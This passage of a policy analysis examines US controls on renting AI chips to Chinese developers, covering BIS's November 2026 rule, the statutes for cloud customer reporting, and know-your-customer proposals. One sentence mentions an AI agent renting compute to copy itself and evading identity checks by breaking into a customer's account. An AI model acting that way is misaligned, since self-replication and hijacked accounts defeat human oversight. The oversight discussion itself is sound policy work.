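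If Chinese companies cannot rent NVIDIA's chips, they may try to design their own and have them made abroad. The rule therefore also tightens the checks on foundries and packaging companies. When such a company handles an advanced chip for a designer that the US government has not approved or authorised, it must presume that the chip is a controlled data centre chip. BIS has now removed some of the ways to overcome this presumption when the designer or its ultimate parent is based in a country that needs a licence for AI chips, so a Chinese company gains little by opening a design office elsewhere.

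BIS also formally scrapped most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on the weights of advanced models. The licence requirement no longer applies worldwide. It again covers the countries in Group D:5 and in two other groups of concern, over national security and missile technology, and it now also covers the five new countries.

### The dispute over past rentals

Morrison Foerster's sharpest criticism is that BIS made "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier data centre projects that gave Chinese companies remote access. If those projects were unlawful, General Prohibition 10 could apply not only to the companies that ran them but also to others who dealt with the chips, such as maintenance firms, lenders and other tenants.

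BIS's own 2009 opinion gives the operators a good defence. The 90-day deadline also helps them, because it would be strange to invite an operator to license a service that had been illegal all along.

BIS could reply that the 2009 opinion was about a shared pool of machines, while the 2023 rule required a licence for any chip destined for a Chinese company. If a data centre operator ordered a cluster to one Chinese customer's specifications and leased all of it to that customer for most of its useful life, officials could argue that the chips had been destined for the customer from the start. That argument is somewhat persuasive for the largest dedicated clusters but looks weak for an ordinary cloud provider with a few Chinese accounts.

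Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that Commerce also imposed the 132-page rule without the usual prior notice and public comment, relying on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The rule is "interim final", so it took effect at once, but the public can comment until 19 January 2027 and BIS can still revise it.

### A Commerce rule that Commerce did not write

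In its press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and that it was acting at their direction. Agencies often consult each other on export controls, but they do not normally say that someone else wrote their rules. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

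The announcement came during a dispute within the administration. A week earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that Commerce was late to restrict NVIDIA's exports to Megaspeed. On the day of the announcement, President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides. Trump left that day for Asia, where he expected to meet the Chinese leader Xi Jinping.

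Before the rule's release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* described it as Commerce's own work and said it could help the department answer its critics. The two accounts are hard to reconcile. Perhaps Treasury and the National Security Council took over a draft that Commerce had been working on for some time, but none of the three has explained the discrepancy.

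The rule's authorship matters mainly for how BIS carries it out. BIS has to interpret the rule, decide on the applications and investigate violations, and its leaders have made it public that someone else wrote the text. If they are unenthusiastic about the rule, case-by-case review gives them plenty of room to be lenient.

### Southeast Asia's response

Singapore was the most exposed of the five countries because of its role as a regional business centre and the attention on Megaspeed. The government said in a statement on 16 November that it did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to get around other countries' laws (quoted in Ang, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, 2026). The next day, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said Singapore could help the United States check how companies in Singapore use AI chips (Tham, *S’pore can facilitate US checks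 on AI chip use*, 2026). By 18 November, the two governments had agreed to follow up on arrangements for "trusted access" to American technology (CNA, *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements*, 2026).

The speed of this response suggests that the listing gave Washington some leverage. Singapore had not objected publicly to the principle. It offered inspections in the hope that its own companies, and legitimate foreign ones, would keep getting chips.

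Malaysia's trade ministry pointed to its own controls. Since July 2025 it has required permits for high-performance American AI chips that leave the country or pass through it. It was also checking whether chips imported by a company called Speedmatrix had later left Malaysia lawfully. The permits address smuggling, but they would not reveal that a Chinese developer was using chips that had never left Malaysia.

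Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, warned that the crackdown could "snuff out" the region's data centre boom. Greg Poling of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, told CNA that companies there would find it "progressively harder" to work with both American and Chinese technology until they had to choose between them. EconoTimes disagreed, arguing that the rule sets tests for particular shipments and uses and does not require every company in the region to leave the Chinese market.

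EconoTimes is right about the text of the rule. A Malaysian operator may keep its Chinese customers if they stay below 12 million TPP, run only recommender systems or obtain a licence. But operators in Malaysia now also need a separate licence for their next order of chips, and one with a large Chinese tenant can expect questions about that tenant. Some will probably decide that the tenant is not worth the trouble, which would prove Poling right without any change to the rule.

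### Whether BIS can enforce it

The rule gives BIS a great deal of new work at once. It has to assess shipments to five countries, including some of the busiest data centre markets in Asia, and to decide by mid-February on applications from operators that already serve Chinese companies. It will also receive two sets of reports, which it will presumably have to review.

The Megaspeed case gives some idea of how fast BIS works. About two years passed between the start of the investigation and the company's addition to the Entity List, even though Singaporean officials joined the inspection. Part of the delay may have been political, as Bessent's complaint implies, and the criminal investigation had passed to the Justice Department. But part of the suspicion was that chips had gone missing, which inspectors can check by counting them. Finding out who has been logging in to chips is harder,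 and the evidence is in the operator's own records.

Senators have proposed having Commerce track AI chips to keep them out of unauthorised places. Tracking would help enforce the five-country licence but do little to enforce the remote-access control, because a Chinese developer can rent a chip in Osaka without the chip leaving its authorised location.

BIS can make strong threats. It can put an operator on the Entity List, as it did with Megaspeed. For countries that tolerate evasion, Commerce has said its options include import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower standing in the export control system. These threats should work well on a data centre company that plans to keep buying from NVIDIA, and on a government like Singapore's. They are weaker against an operator that already has the chips it needs, or a shell company that exists for a single contract.

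The rule therefore depends heavily on several hundred suppliers, resellers and data centres checking their own customers honestly. The large ones probably will, since they have the most to lose and can afford the lawyers. A Chinese developer that still wants to rent at scale without a licence will look for companies that don't, and BIS will probably learn about those deals from journalists, as it did with several earlier ones.

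## What US law lets the government require of a provider

An American provider that rents chips in Virginia to a company from Shanghai currently has no routine duty to report the rental to the government. The Commerce Department could probably create one, but each of the three statutes it might use has a gap. Without such a duty, a 1986 privacy law may bar the provider from sharing the information voluntarily.

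### Emergency powers need a foreign interest

The 2021 order on foreign cloud customers is based on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. Before using the act, the president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The president may then investigate, regulate or prohibit many kinds of dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has any interest. The act also lets the president require people to keep records of such dealings and report on them, and a customer-reporting rule depends on this power.

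The act can cover computing as well as bank accounts and cargo. For example, the Justice Department's rule *Preventing Access to US Sensitive Personal Data and Government Related Data* (2025) restricts transactions that could give certain countries access to Americans' sensitive data in bulk.

IEEPA does not cover a rental between an American provider and a wholly American customer, but it may cover one to an American company with a foreign owner. In *Global Relief Foundation v. O'Neill* (2002), a federal appeals court refused to stop the Treasury from freezing the assets of a charity incorporated in Illinois. The court reasoned that what matters under the act is who benefits from property, regardless of who holds legal title. That reasoning would help Commerce regulate rentals to a Delaware company that a Chinese developer secretly owns.

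Courts have limited the act in other ways. In 2020, federal judges relied partly on its exemption for "informational materials" to block restrictions on TikTok. In February 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the power to regulate imports does not include a power to impose tariffs. These rulings do little to weaken a reporting duty, since the act explicitly provides for reports and a paid rental of chips is not informational material. A harder problem is that a duty has to address the emergency the president declared. The current emergency concerns cyberattacks, so a report meant to slow China's AI industry would probably need a new declaration.

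### The Defense Production Act covers Americans but keeps expiring

The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to organise industry for the Korean War, lets the president demand information from businesses, including for studies of how well American industry can support national defence. A company that wilfully refuses commits a crime. Commerce chose this act for its September 2024 proposal on American developers and cluster owners because it applies even when no foreign party is involved.

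Most of the act is temporary, however, including the power to demand information. Congress has renewed the act at least 53 times since 1950, and it lapsed as recently as October and November 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The stopgap funding law described in Smith's *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* (2026) moved the expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026. The text of the extension is in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026).

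In April, a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a longer renewal, in a bill that would extend the act to September 2031. By mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). A quarterly reporting system would be unreliable if its legal basis could lapse between two reports.

The main legal objection to using the act for AI is that Congress authorised studies of industry, whereas a permanent duty to report training runs and safety tests looks more like regulation. A one-off survey of who rents large clusters would be much easier to defend. Commerce never finalised the September proposal, so no court has ruled on it. The government's position has weakened since President Biden signed his 2023 order, because in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) the Supreme Court told judges to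 stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

### Export law is permanent but built around things that move

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 needs neither a declared emergency nor regular renewal, but it is weak for this purpose because it mainly regulates the movement of items. The U.S. Code (2021) defines a re-export to include releasing technology or source code to a foreigner outside the United States, but a customer who only rents a chip's processing power receives neither.

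Lawyers disagree about how much this matters. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) presents the bill as giving BIS new powers, including the power to punish violations. Latham & Watkins refers more cautiously to what many "perceive" as a gap in BIS's powers. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the AI policy institute IAPS, supports the bill but finds the Senate version's definition of cloud infrastructure services too narrow. If that version became law unchanged, some rentals could still fall outside it.

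The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already limits Americans' help with weapons work, and those limits could be extended to more cloud rentals. Its *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including US Persons Activities Controls* (2024) traces the limits to a 1994 presidential order on weapons of mass destruction and proposes wider controls for foreign military and intelligence users.

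The act does not give BIS general authority over purely domestic customers, but export controls can still disrupt their business, as they did for American users of Anthropic's models in June 2026. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that Commerce restored access to one model, Mythos 5, for about 100 vetted American companies, federal agencies and national laboratories on 26 June, and lifted the controls entirely four days later.

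BIS may also inspect records and issue subpoenas to enforce the act. Companies have few ways to challenge BIS in court, because Congress exempted most export control decisions from the law that normally governs court review of agency actions. They can still argue that BIS violated the Constitution or exceeded its statutory powers. Requiring providers to routinely report every large rental inside the United States would invite the second argument.

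### What the Stored Communications Act forbids

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits what technology companies may disclose about their customers. It distinguishes the contents of communications from other records. Contents are the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a message, which for a cloud customer could include the code and training data it uploads. Other records include the customer's name, bills and login times.

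A provider covered by the act generally may not disclose contents to anyone. It may give records to private parties, but not to a government body. The act would therefore allow cloud companies to pool billing records to catch training runs split across providers, if no government agency ran the pool or received the records. Competition law or the customer's contract might still prevent this.

The act has several exceptions. A provider may disclose either kind of information:

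- with the customer's consent
- when disclosure is a necessary part of providing the service or protecting the provider's own rights or property
- to the government, if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury and that the matter cannot wait

A provider may also give contents to the police if it came across them by accident and they appear to concern a crime. No equivalent exception covers records, so a provider that accidentally found a file describing a crime could hand over the file but would need another legal ground to hand over the customer's bill.

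The Stored Communications Act limits how the government can compel a provider to disclose customer data. The government can get basic account details with a subpoena, which needs no judge's approval. For more detailed records, it needs a court order based on specific facts showing that the records are relevant to a criminal investigation. In practice, investigators get a search warrant for the contents of communications, largely because a federal appeals court required one for stored email in *United States v. Warshak* (2010).

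A regulation requiring providers to submit customer records every quarter is not one of those routes. Commerce could argue that IEEPA's explicit reporting power is enough by itself, but the privacy act is newer and more specific. It would be safer for Commerce to require providers to include consent to such reports in their customer contracts, although a court might doubt that the consent is valid if the government made it a condition of getting any service.

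### Whether renting chips falls under the act

Congress knew in 1986 that businesses sent data to outside companies' mainframes for processing, and it covered those companies under the term "remote computing service", meaning computer storage or processing offered to the public over an electronic communications system. Ordinary IaaS fits that description well, because a customer sends its data over a network and the provider's machines store and process it.

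The argument that the act applies is weaker for a cluster that a provider builds for one customer under a negotiated contract, because the provider may not be offering the service "to the public". In *Andersen Consulting v. UOP* (1998), a federal court found that a company had not offered a service to the public when it let a contractor use its internal email system. But that company did not sell email service, whereas a cloud provider will usually rent a cluster to anyone who can pay. The act probably does not cover a landlord that supplies only the building and electricity, since the landlord does not store or process data.

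Measurements of a chip's power draw and hours of use look like records, because they do not carry a message from the customer. In *In re Zynga Privacy Litigation* (2014), a federal appeals court distinguished the message a person means to send from information a computer automatically generates about it. Very detailed measurements could be treated differently, because researchers have used physical measurements of chips to reconstruct users' text.

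A cautious provider will assume the act applies, because a customer can sue over an unlawful disclosure and recover its losses. A developer that lost a large contract because of the disclosure could claim substantial damages.

### Bank records and phone locations

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches, usually by requiring a warrant. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a bank customer had no such protection for cheques and deposit slips in the bank's files, because he had given the information to the bank. This principle, known as the third-party doctrine, seems to cover a cloud customer's bills too.

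Two years earlier, in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the court had upheld rules that made banks keep records and report large cash transactions. This is the closest precedent for requiring cloud providers to report large rentals. The banks were parties to the transactions, as a provider is to a rental, and the reports covered only sums above $10,000. Two justices in the majority warned that significantly extending the reporting requirements would raise serious constitutional questions.

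*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited the third-party doctrine. The police had obtained 127 days of location records from a suspect's phone companies without a warrant. The court held by five votes to four that this was a search, because the records gave a detailed history of his movements and he could hardly avoid creating them. The majority called its decision narrow, left *Miller* in place and did not consider methods used for foreign affairs or national security.

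A report that a company rented 20,000 chips for 90 days is much closer to *Miller* than to *Carpenter*, because it reveals a business transaction and nothing about anyone's private life. Continuous readings from every chip are harder to classify, because a customer cannot avoid producing them and they may reveal how its model works. But *Carpenter* was about an individual's privacy, and a company would have trouble claiming the same interest. A foreign company with little presence in the United States may have no Fourth Amendment rights at all.

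Code, training data and model weights deserve stronger protection, because customers store them on the provider's machines without intending its staff to read them. If the government ordered providers to search those files, courts would probably treat the providers as government agents and apply the Fourth Amendment. The amendment does not apply to a provider that searches on its own initiative, although its contract with the customer and the 1986 act might.

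Providers have their own rights when the government wants to inspect their records. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a city law that let police inspect hotels' guest registers on demand and punished owners who refused. The city could make hotels keep registers, but it had to give owners a chance to object to a neutral decision-maker before punishing them for refusing an inspection. A rule that lets Commerce inspect providers' customer files should offer the same chance.

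### Trade secrets and confidentiality clauses

The size and timing of a training run can be valuable to a competitor, but that does not usually excuse a company from a mandatory report, because federal law protects trade secrets mainly by restricting what officials do with them. An official who discloses a trade secret without authority can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year, and agencies can withhold confidential business information when they answer public records requests. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government may owe compensation if it promises to keep a company's secrets and then discloses them.

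Contracts matter more when a provider wants to volunteer information, because confidentiality clauses usually allow disclosures that the law requires but may not allow those it merely permits. A provider can avoid this problem by reserving the right in its contracts to report suspected export violations, which would also help show consent under the 1986 act.

Since 2016, federal law has protected individuals, including employees, who reveal a trade secret to an official in confidence, solely to report a suspected violation of law. This protection does not lift the 1986 act's limits on handing over customer records. Congress has considered encouraging such tips about chip exports. According to the Congressional Record, the Senate adopted an amended text of the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which begins with findings about the value of people who accurately report export violations.

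### A customer with a hidden owner

Suppose a Delaware company called Calder rents 4,000 H100s from an American provider in Virginia. The provider's billing staff notice that a firm in Shenzhen pays the invoices. They search company registers and find that a Chinese AI developer seems to own Calder through two shell companies.

The provider probably doesn't have to report anything, because the rental needs no export licence and the 2024 proposal never took effect. That changes if the owner is under Treasury sanctions that block its property. Those sanctions also cover companies in which blocked owners together hold at least 50 per cent, directly or indirectly. The provider would then have to freeze any of Calder's property it held, such as a prepaid balance, and report this to the Treasury within ten business days.

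BIS adopted a similar ownership test for its Entity List in September 2025. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Expands End User Controls to Cover Affiliates* (2025) explains that, until then, BIS had treated a listed company's affiliates as separate unless they were acting for it. BIS then suspended the change until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). Unless BIS has extended the suspension, suppliers now need a licence to send controlled items to a company at least half owned by listed firms. Renting chips in Virginia to Calder does not send it any item, so this test alone would not stop the rental.

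If the same chips were in Osaka, the provider would need a licence to supply them to Calder, because their total of about 63 million TPP is five times the threshold in the November 2026 rule. BIS would learn about the customer from the application. If the provider had already broken the rule, BIS would encourage it to disclose the violation but generally could not punish it just for failing to do so.

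The Virginia provider may want to warn Commerce anyway. If the 1986 act applies, suspicion about Calder's ownership is not enough to justify a warning, and even giving Calder's name would disclose a customer record. The provider could rely on consent if its contract allowed such reports. It might also invoke its own rights if Calder had defrauded it, but that argument is weak when the customer pays on time. It can still question Calder or, if the contract permits, close the account.

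A provider can share more with the government if Calder uses the servers to attack other companies. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share technical signs of an attack with the government despite other laws. *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that this act also now runs only to 11 December. The act would not help in the more likely case, where Calder trains a language model, because that is not an attack.

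| Information | May the provider volunteer it to Commerce? | What an investigator needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total chips rented to foreign customers, with no names | Yes | A request, or a survey under the Defense Production Act |
| Calder's name, address, source of payment and login times | Only under an exception | A subpoena |
| Detailed logs of Calder's chip use and network traffic | Only under an exception | A court order |
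| Calder's code, training data and model weights | Only under an exception | A search warrant |

Storing the files abroad would not protect them, because a 2018 law lets American investigators with a court order obtain data that US providers hold in other countries, according to a 2025 hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives. Calder might not find out, because a court can order the provider to keep the demand secret. David Kris, a former assistant attorney general for national security, has proposed that in such cases the government notify an independent "data proxy", who could go to court on the customer's behalf.

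Commerce could therefore get Calder's name and payment details fairly easily if it already suspected the company. But the provider noticed the problem first and may not be allowed to report it.

### The Cloud Security Act

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and John Moolenaar, a Republican who chairs the House committee on China, announced a bill to change this on 26 June 2026. According to the official House record, the *Cloud Security Act* (2026) would amend the 1986 act's definitions and its exceptions for contents and for records. The new exceptions would let providers notify the government about "specified foreign entities", a term from the tax code that includes Chinese companies and the companies they control.

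*Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026) describes a bill that would let providers voluntarily tell Commerce about suspected misuse by customers linked to US adversaries. The sponsors argue that China can rent chips it is not allowed to buy, and that providers now take a legal risk if they report this. They are broadly right about the law, at least for ordinary cloud services.

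In the Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole* (2026), Moolenaar promised that the bill "will require" providers to protect national security by verifying who their users are, but the bill contains no such requirement. Gottheimer had proposed one in a January draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026), which would have made providers verify foreign customers and notify intelligence agencies when an entity linked to China or another adversary used their services. Commerce would have had 180 days to write the regulations.

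Critics do not appear to have published detailed objections to the June bill, but some are easy to anticipate. A provider could send the government contents or records that investigators would otherwise need a judge's approval to obtain, and its suspicion about who owns the customer might be mistaken. Other critics could object that the bill is too weak, since a provider that earns millions of dollars from Calder has little reason to report it voluntarily. Because the bill amends the 1986 act, a confidentiality clause in Calder's contract might also remain enforceable.

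"Misuse" is also hard to define because renting chips in Virginia to a Chinese company is legal. Commerce could use a report about Calder to look for sanctions violations or military work, or to consider adding its owner to the Entity List, but it could not penalise the rental itself. The reports would be more useful if Congress also passed the Remote Access Security Act and BIS then required a licence for such rentals.

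The House sent the Cloud Security Act to its Judiciary Committee on 30 June, and the committee does not appear to have acted on it since. Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

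## How far reporting duties should go

The Cloud Security Act would let providers report suspicious customers but would not require them to. Other proposals would have providers verify their customers, report large training runs, monitor customers during the rental or cut them off. Many of the arguments come from public comments on the 2024 proposal. Commerce accepted those comments until 29 April 2024. Microsoft published a new plan on 8 December 2026.

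The table shows how much each policy would cover of a provider's dealings with Lindholt, a fictional Copenhagen start-up that wants 20,000 H100s for 90 days.

| Policy | What the provider would do about Lindholt | Would an American customer get the same treatment? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No new duty | Run whatever checks it chooses | Yes |
| Voluntary reports | Tell Commerce if it wants to and the law allows it | Depends on the law |
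| Identity checks on foreign customers | Verify the company and its founders | No, once the provider accepts that it is American |
| Checks above a compute threshold | Verify the company because of the size of its order | Yes |
| Reports of large training runs | Tell Commerce what Lindholt plans to train | Not under the 2024 proposal |
| Continuous monitoring | Look for new owners, resale or misuse during the 90 days | Yes |
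| Power to order a cut-off | Stop the service if the government says so | Depends on the law |

### Leaving it to the providers

Some commenters opposed the 2024 proposal entirely. The Consumer Choice Center, a consumer group, objected on grounds of privacy, free speech and online commerce in *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk*. Microsoft and Google Cloud told Commerce that their existing measures against abuse met the government's aims, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *Cloud service providers argue for ‘risk-based approach’ to prevent abuse*, which probably describes the 2021 consultation.

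That argument is reasonable for hackers, who often pay with stolen cards, so a provider loses money by serving them. But a Chinese AI developer that pays its bills is a good customer. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology that supports mandatory checks, points out that it took journalists to discover Shenzhen University's use of AWS.

The rental was generally lawful, so it is fair to say that AWS had missed nothing. But officials deciding whether such rentals should stay lawful had no way to find out how many there were.

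The Trump administration's position is less clear. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft AI Safety Can't Wait*, drawing on other outlets, reports that the administration opposes AI regulation and would probably veto a bipartisan bill. Yet in November 2026 it made foreign data centres investigate who owns their customers, so it apparently does not object to customer checks as such.

### Letting providers report if they wish

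The sponsors of the Cloud Security Act favour voluntary reports. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, explored a related idea when it commented on the 2024 proposal. It worked with the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which security companies share information about attacks, to study how providers could set up the abuse-deterrence programmes that would exempt them from identity checks. A provider that reports only what worries its staff will probably send fewer and better reports than one that fills in a form for every foreign customer.

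However, a provider has little reason to report a valuable customer. NVIDIA stopped selling to Megaspeed only after Commerce had asked for its sales records, which suggests that government attention is more effective than goodwill. Supporters of voluntary reporting can reply that allowing providers to report has little downside and would at least help those that want to.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thinks voluntary measures are no longer enough. In September 2026, six leading AI companies agreed to safety standards that President Trump called "morally binding". In December, Smith asked for legislation because self-regulation "seldom sustains public trust" as a technology grows more powerful, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Microsoft head urges Congress to mandate US AI safety testing laws*.

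### Checking who foreign customers are

Both the Trump and Biden administrations have proposed identity checks on foreign cloud customers. An investigator who traces an attack to a rented server first needs the renter's name, and an export official needs to know who owns the customer. Even the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), a business lobby, acknowledged these aims before listing its concerns.

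Trade associations mostly objected to the proposal's breadth. SIIA, which represents software and information companies, complained of legal inconsistencies, overly broad definitions and burdensome compliance. BSA, another software association, asked Commerce to clearly exclude PaaS and SaaS, and to consider carrying out the 2021 order on hackers separately from the 2023 order on AI.

It makes sense to separate checks meant for hackers from checks meant for AI developers, because the former have to cover huge numbers of cheap accounts while the latter can concentrate on a few expensive ones. But excluding every platform service would be a mistake, because a developer could train a model on some of them.

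Customers can also lie, and a hacker who needs one server can borrow or buy an identity. Lying is much harder for a customer as large as Lindholt, because the provider will negotiate with it in person and look into its finances. Identity checks are therefore most reliable for the largest customers. The 2024 proposal would have exempted the American ones from these checks.

### Checking everyone above a threshold

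Egan and Heim's 2023 scheme had no such exemption. A Chinese developer could not have avoided it by renting through a Delaware company, because the provider would have verified any customer that used enough compute. Egan and Heim also argued, more unusually, that checks could stop an AI agent from renting computers for itself, for instance to make copies, because the agent would have to pass as a real legal entity. An agent that broke into an existing customer's account would get around the checks.

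Interconnected, a technology newsletter, supported customer checks in 2023 but argued that the amount of compute was the wrong trigger, because regulators would want to know if a terrorist group or a blacklisted company ran even a tiny job on AI chips. It proposed that providers constantly compare their customer lists with government blacklists and automatically report any unknown new customer who started using AI computing. Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher, told Semafor that a compute threshold would cover only large language models and miss harmful tools such as facial recognition, which need far less compute.

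Both are right about what a threshold misses, which is a reason to add other rules while keeping the threshold. Sanctions already forbid serving a blocked customer, however little compute it rents, and the harm from facial recognition depends on how people use it. Automatically reporting every new customer would also overwhelm Commerce with reports on students and small companies.

The number of customers covered depends almost entirely on where the government sets the threshold. A customer would need about 32,500 H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 90 days. If all the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, roughly 14 million H100-equivalents, were rented out in blocks of that size, there would be about 430 customers. With blocks of 760 H100s, the threshold in the November 2026 rule, there would be about 18,000. These are upper limits for that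 date, since owners use many of the chips themselves.

### Reporting large training runs

A report on a training run shows the government what a customer is doing, as well as who the customer is. Egan and Heim hoped that this kind of oversight would give officials warning of sudden advances and a better understanding of the technology. They also thought it could help the government check whether AI companies were keeping their voluntary promises.

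Providers answered that they often do not know what a customer is training. The i2Coalition, a group of companies that run internet infrastructure, asked Commerce in its *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) to let providers rely on customers' own certifications about their AI models.

A certification alone would defeat much of the purpose, because the government would just get the developer's own account through the provider. The certification becomes more useful if the provider checks it against the bill and asks about any total that looks far too small for the number of chips.

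Commerce could also divide the report between the provider and the developer. The provider would send the customer's identity, the number of chips and the dates, which it already has on record. The developer would report directly to Commerce on its training practices, the protection of its model weights and any past security breaches. That should produce more accurate answers than the 2024 proposal, and the provider would not receive information it doesn't need.

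### Watching the customer during the rental

An identity check only establishes who a customer is on the day it signs up. Lindholt might later sell itself to a company in Shanghai or sublet half its chips. In its white paper *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026), Microsoft therefore asks governments to require providers to look for later activity that "indicates compromise, evasion, or serious misuse".

The white paper's executive summary does not specify what providers would measure. A provider could watch the account for a new owner, an unfamiliar source of payment or logins from an unexpected country, much as it already does to prevent fraud. Or it could measure the chips' power use and network traffic to infer what the customer is running. Chip monitoring is a less mature method that produces false alarms, and it is more intrusive because detailed measurements can reveal a lot about the customer's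 work.

The Global Network Initiative, an alliance that includes technology companies and human rights groups, was already worried about how the 2024 proposal would have providers collect and disclose information about users (GNI 2024). Microsoft's plan could involve considerably more collection and disclosure. Watching only the largest customers' accounts would address much of that concern, and would have been enough to notice the payments from Shenzhen in the hypothetical Calder case. Providers could reserve chip measurements for customers whose bills don't match what they have declared.

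### Ordering a provider to stop

Egan and Heim proposed that providers end a large customer's access if the customer failed to complete its checks. Microsoft wants a law that gives the government a wider power in advance. The government would first demand information, tests, safeguards or monitoring, and could then restrict a company's access to compute or put the work under "stronger public control". Smith suggested in a television interview that by 2029 or 2030 the largest amounts of compute might belong in a national laboratory instead of at Microsoft, AWS or Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law*).

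Cutting off compute is the only policy in the table that can stop a dangerous training run in progress, but it also does the most harm if officials are wrong. At an assumed $2 per chip per hour, a week's suspension would cost Lindholt about $6.7 million in rent for idle chips. The company could probably resume training from a saved copy of the model, so it would mainly lose money and time. The same order against a company that serves millions of users would affect those users immediately.

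The US government has already done something similar to AI models. Wheatley (2026) reports in *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* that abrupt export controls in June 2026 forced Anthropic to disable its newest models. The episode shows that officials can reverse such an order within weeks, but can also issue one with very little warning. KBY Technologies notes that Smith's answer to doubts about regulators includes review by the courts. Such review would help a developer only if the judge ruled within days.

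### Microsoft's position from 2023 to 2026

Microsoft has supported customer checks in principle since 2023, but has opposed important parts of the one detailed rule the government proposed. Its 2023 blueprint, *Governing AI*, proposed KY3C, short for knowing one's cloud, customers and content. The company said in Technology Record that it borrowed the approach from banks. That September, Smith (2023) told senators that the law should require AI developers to know "their customer, their cloud, and their content".

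Commerce published its proposal four months later. Microsoft asked Commerce to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements", according to *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers* (Friedman, 2024).

These positions may be consistent. The 2024 proposal covered any foreigner who opened a trial account. In the 2026 white paper, Microsoft focuses on customers who obtain "frontier-scale compute" or special access to high-risk model capabilities, and on whoever ultimately controls that access. Microsoft may have wanted thorough checks on a few customers all along. But a duty is easier to endorse before anyone has defined it, and the white paper's executive summary gives no numerical threshold for "frontier-scale".

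Microsoft also wants the checks to cover intermediaries, which would include the resellers that hid some Chinese customers. It wants governments to agree on common rules for when a provider must look more closely, how it verifies owners and what records it keeps. Smith hopes Congress will pass a law in the first half of 2027. Giella (2026) reported in *Microsoft warns AI companies can't be trusted to police themselves* that customer checks are part of one of the plan's five steps, and that another is mandatory government testing of the most advanced models.

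Microsoft has a lot of money at stake. It would exempt open-weight models behind the frontier from government testing, and Smith presents customer checks as a way to deal with their risks, according to NodoZone's *Microsoft propone controles de identidad para la IA en la nube* (2026). These models benefit cloud companies because, according to The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026), they spread demand for compute well beyond a few major developers. Restricting them could cost Microsoft more than checking customers would.

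In *Microsoft doesn't follow the AI safety rules it just pitched to Congress*, Endicott (2026) thinks the campaign looks like "pulling up the ladder on smaller rivals". NodoZone is more cautious and calls the claim that Microsoft would benefit an unproven interpretation. Other parts of the plan, such as limits on how much compute private firms may use, would clearly hurt the company. Microsoft's commercial interest is a good reason to examine the threshold closely, but not to dismiss the plan.

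### How far the comparison with banks holds

Supporters of customer checks often point to banks, which have had to know their customers for decades, with mixed results. In the 2023 fiscal year, American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious-activity reports and about 20.8 million reports of large cash transactions, according to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network.

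The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, published figures from 19 of them in 2018. In 2017 those banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed around 640,000 suspicious-activity reports. Among the banks that kept track, a median of 4 per cent of reports led to follow-up questions from law enforcement. If that rate applied to all 19 banks, about one alert in 625 led to such questions.

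The banks spent about $2.4 billion a year on anti-money-laundering and sanctions compliance. This comes to $3,750 per suspicious-activity report, although the money also paid for everything else their compliance departments did.

The institute wanted lighter rules, and counting follow-up questions misses some of the reports' uses, because investigators can search the reports in a database years later without contacting the bank. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, surveyed six federal law enforcement agencies for a 2020 study and estimated that more than 72 per cent of the relevant staff had used bank reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. So the collection as a whole is valuable, even though most individual reports never seem to help an investigation.

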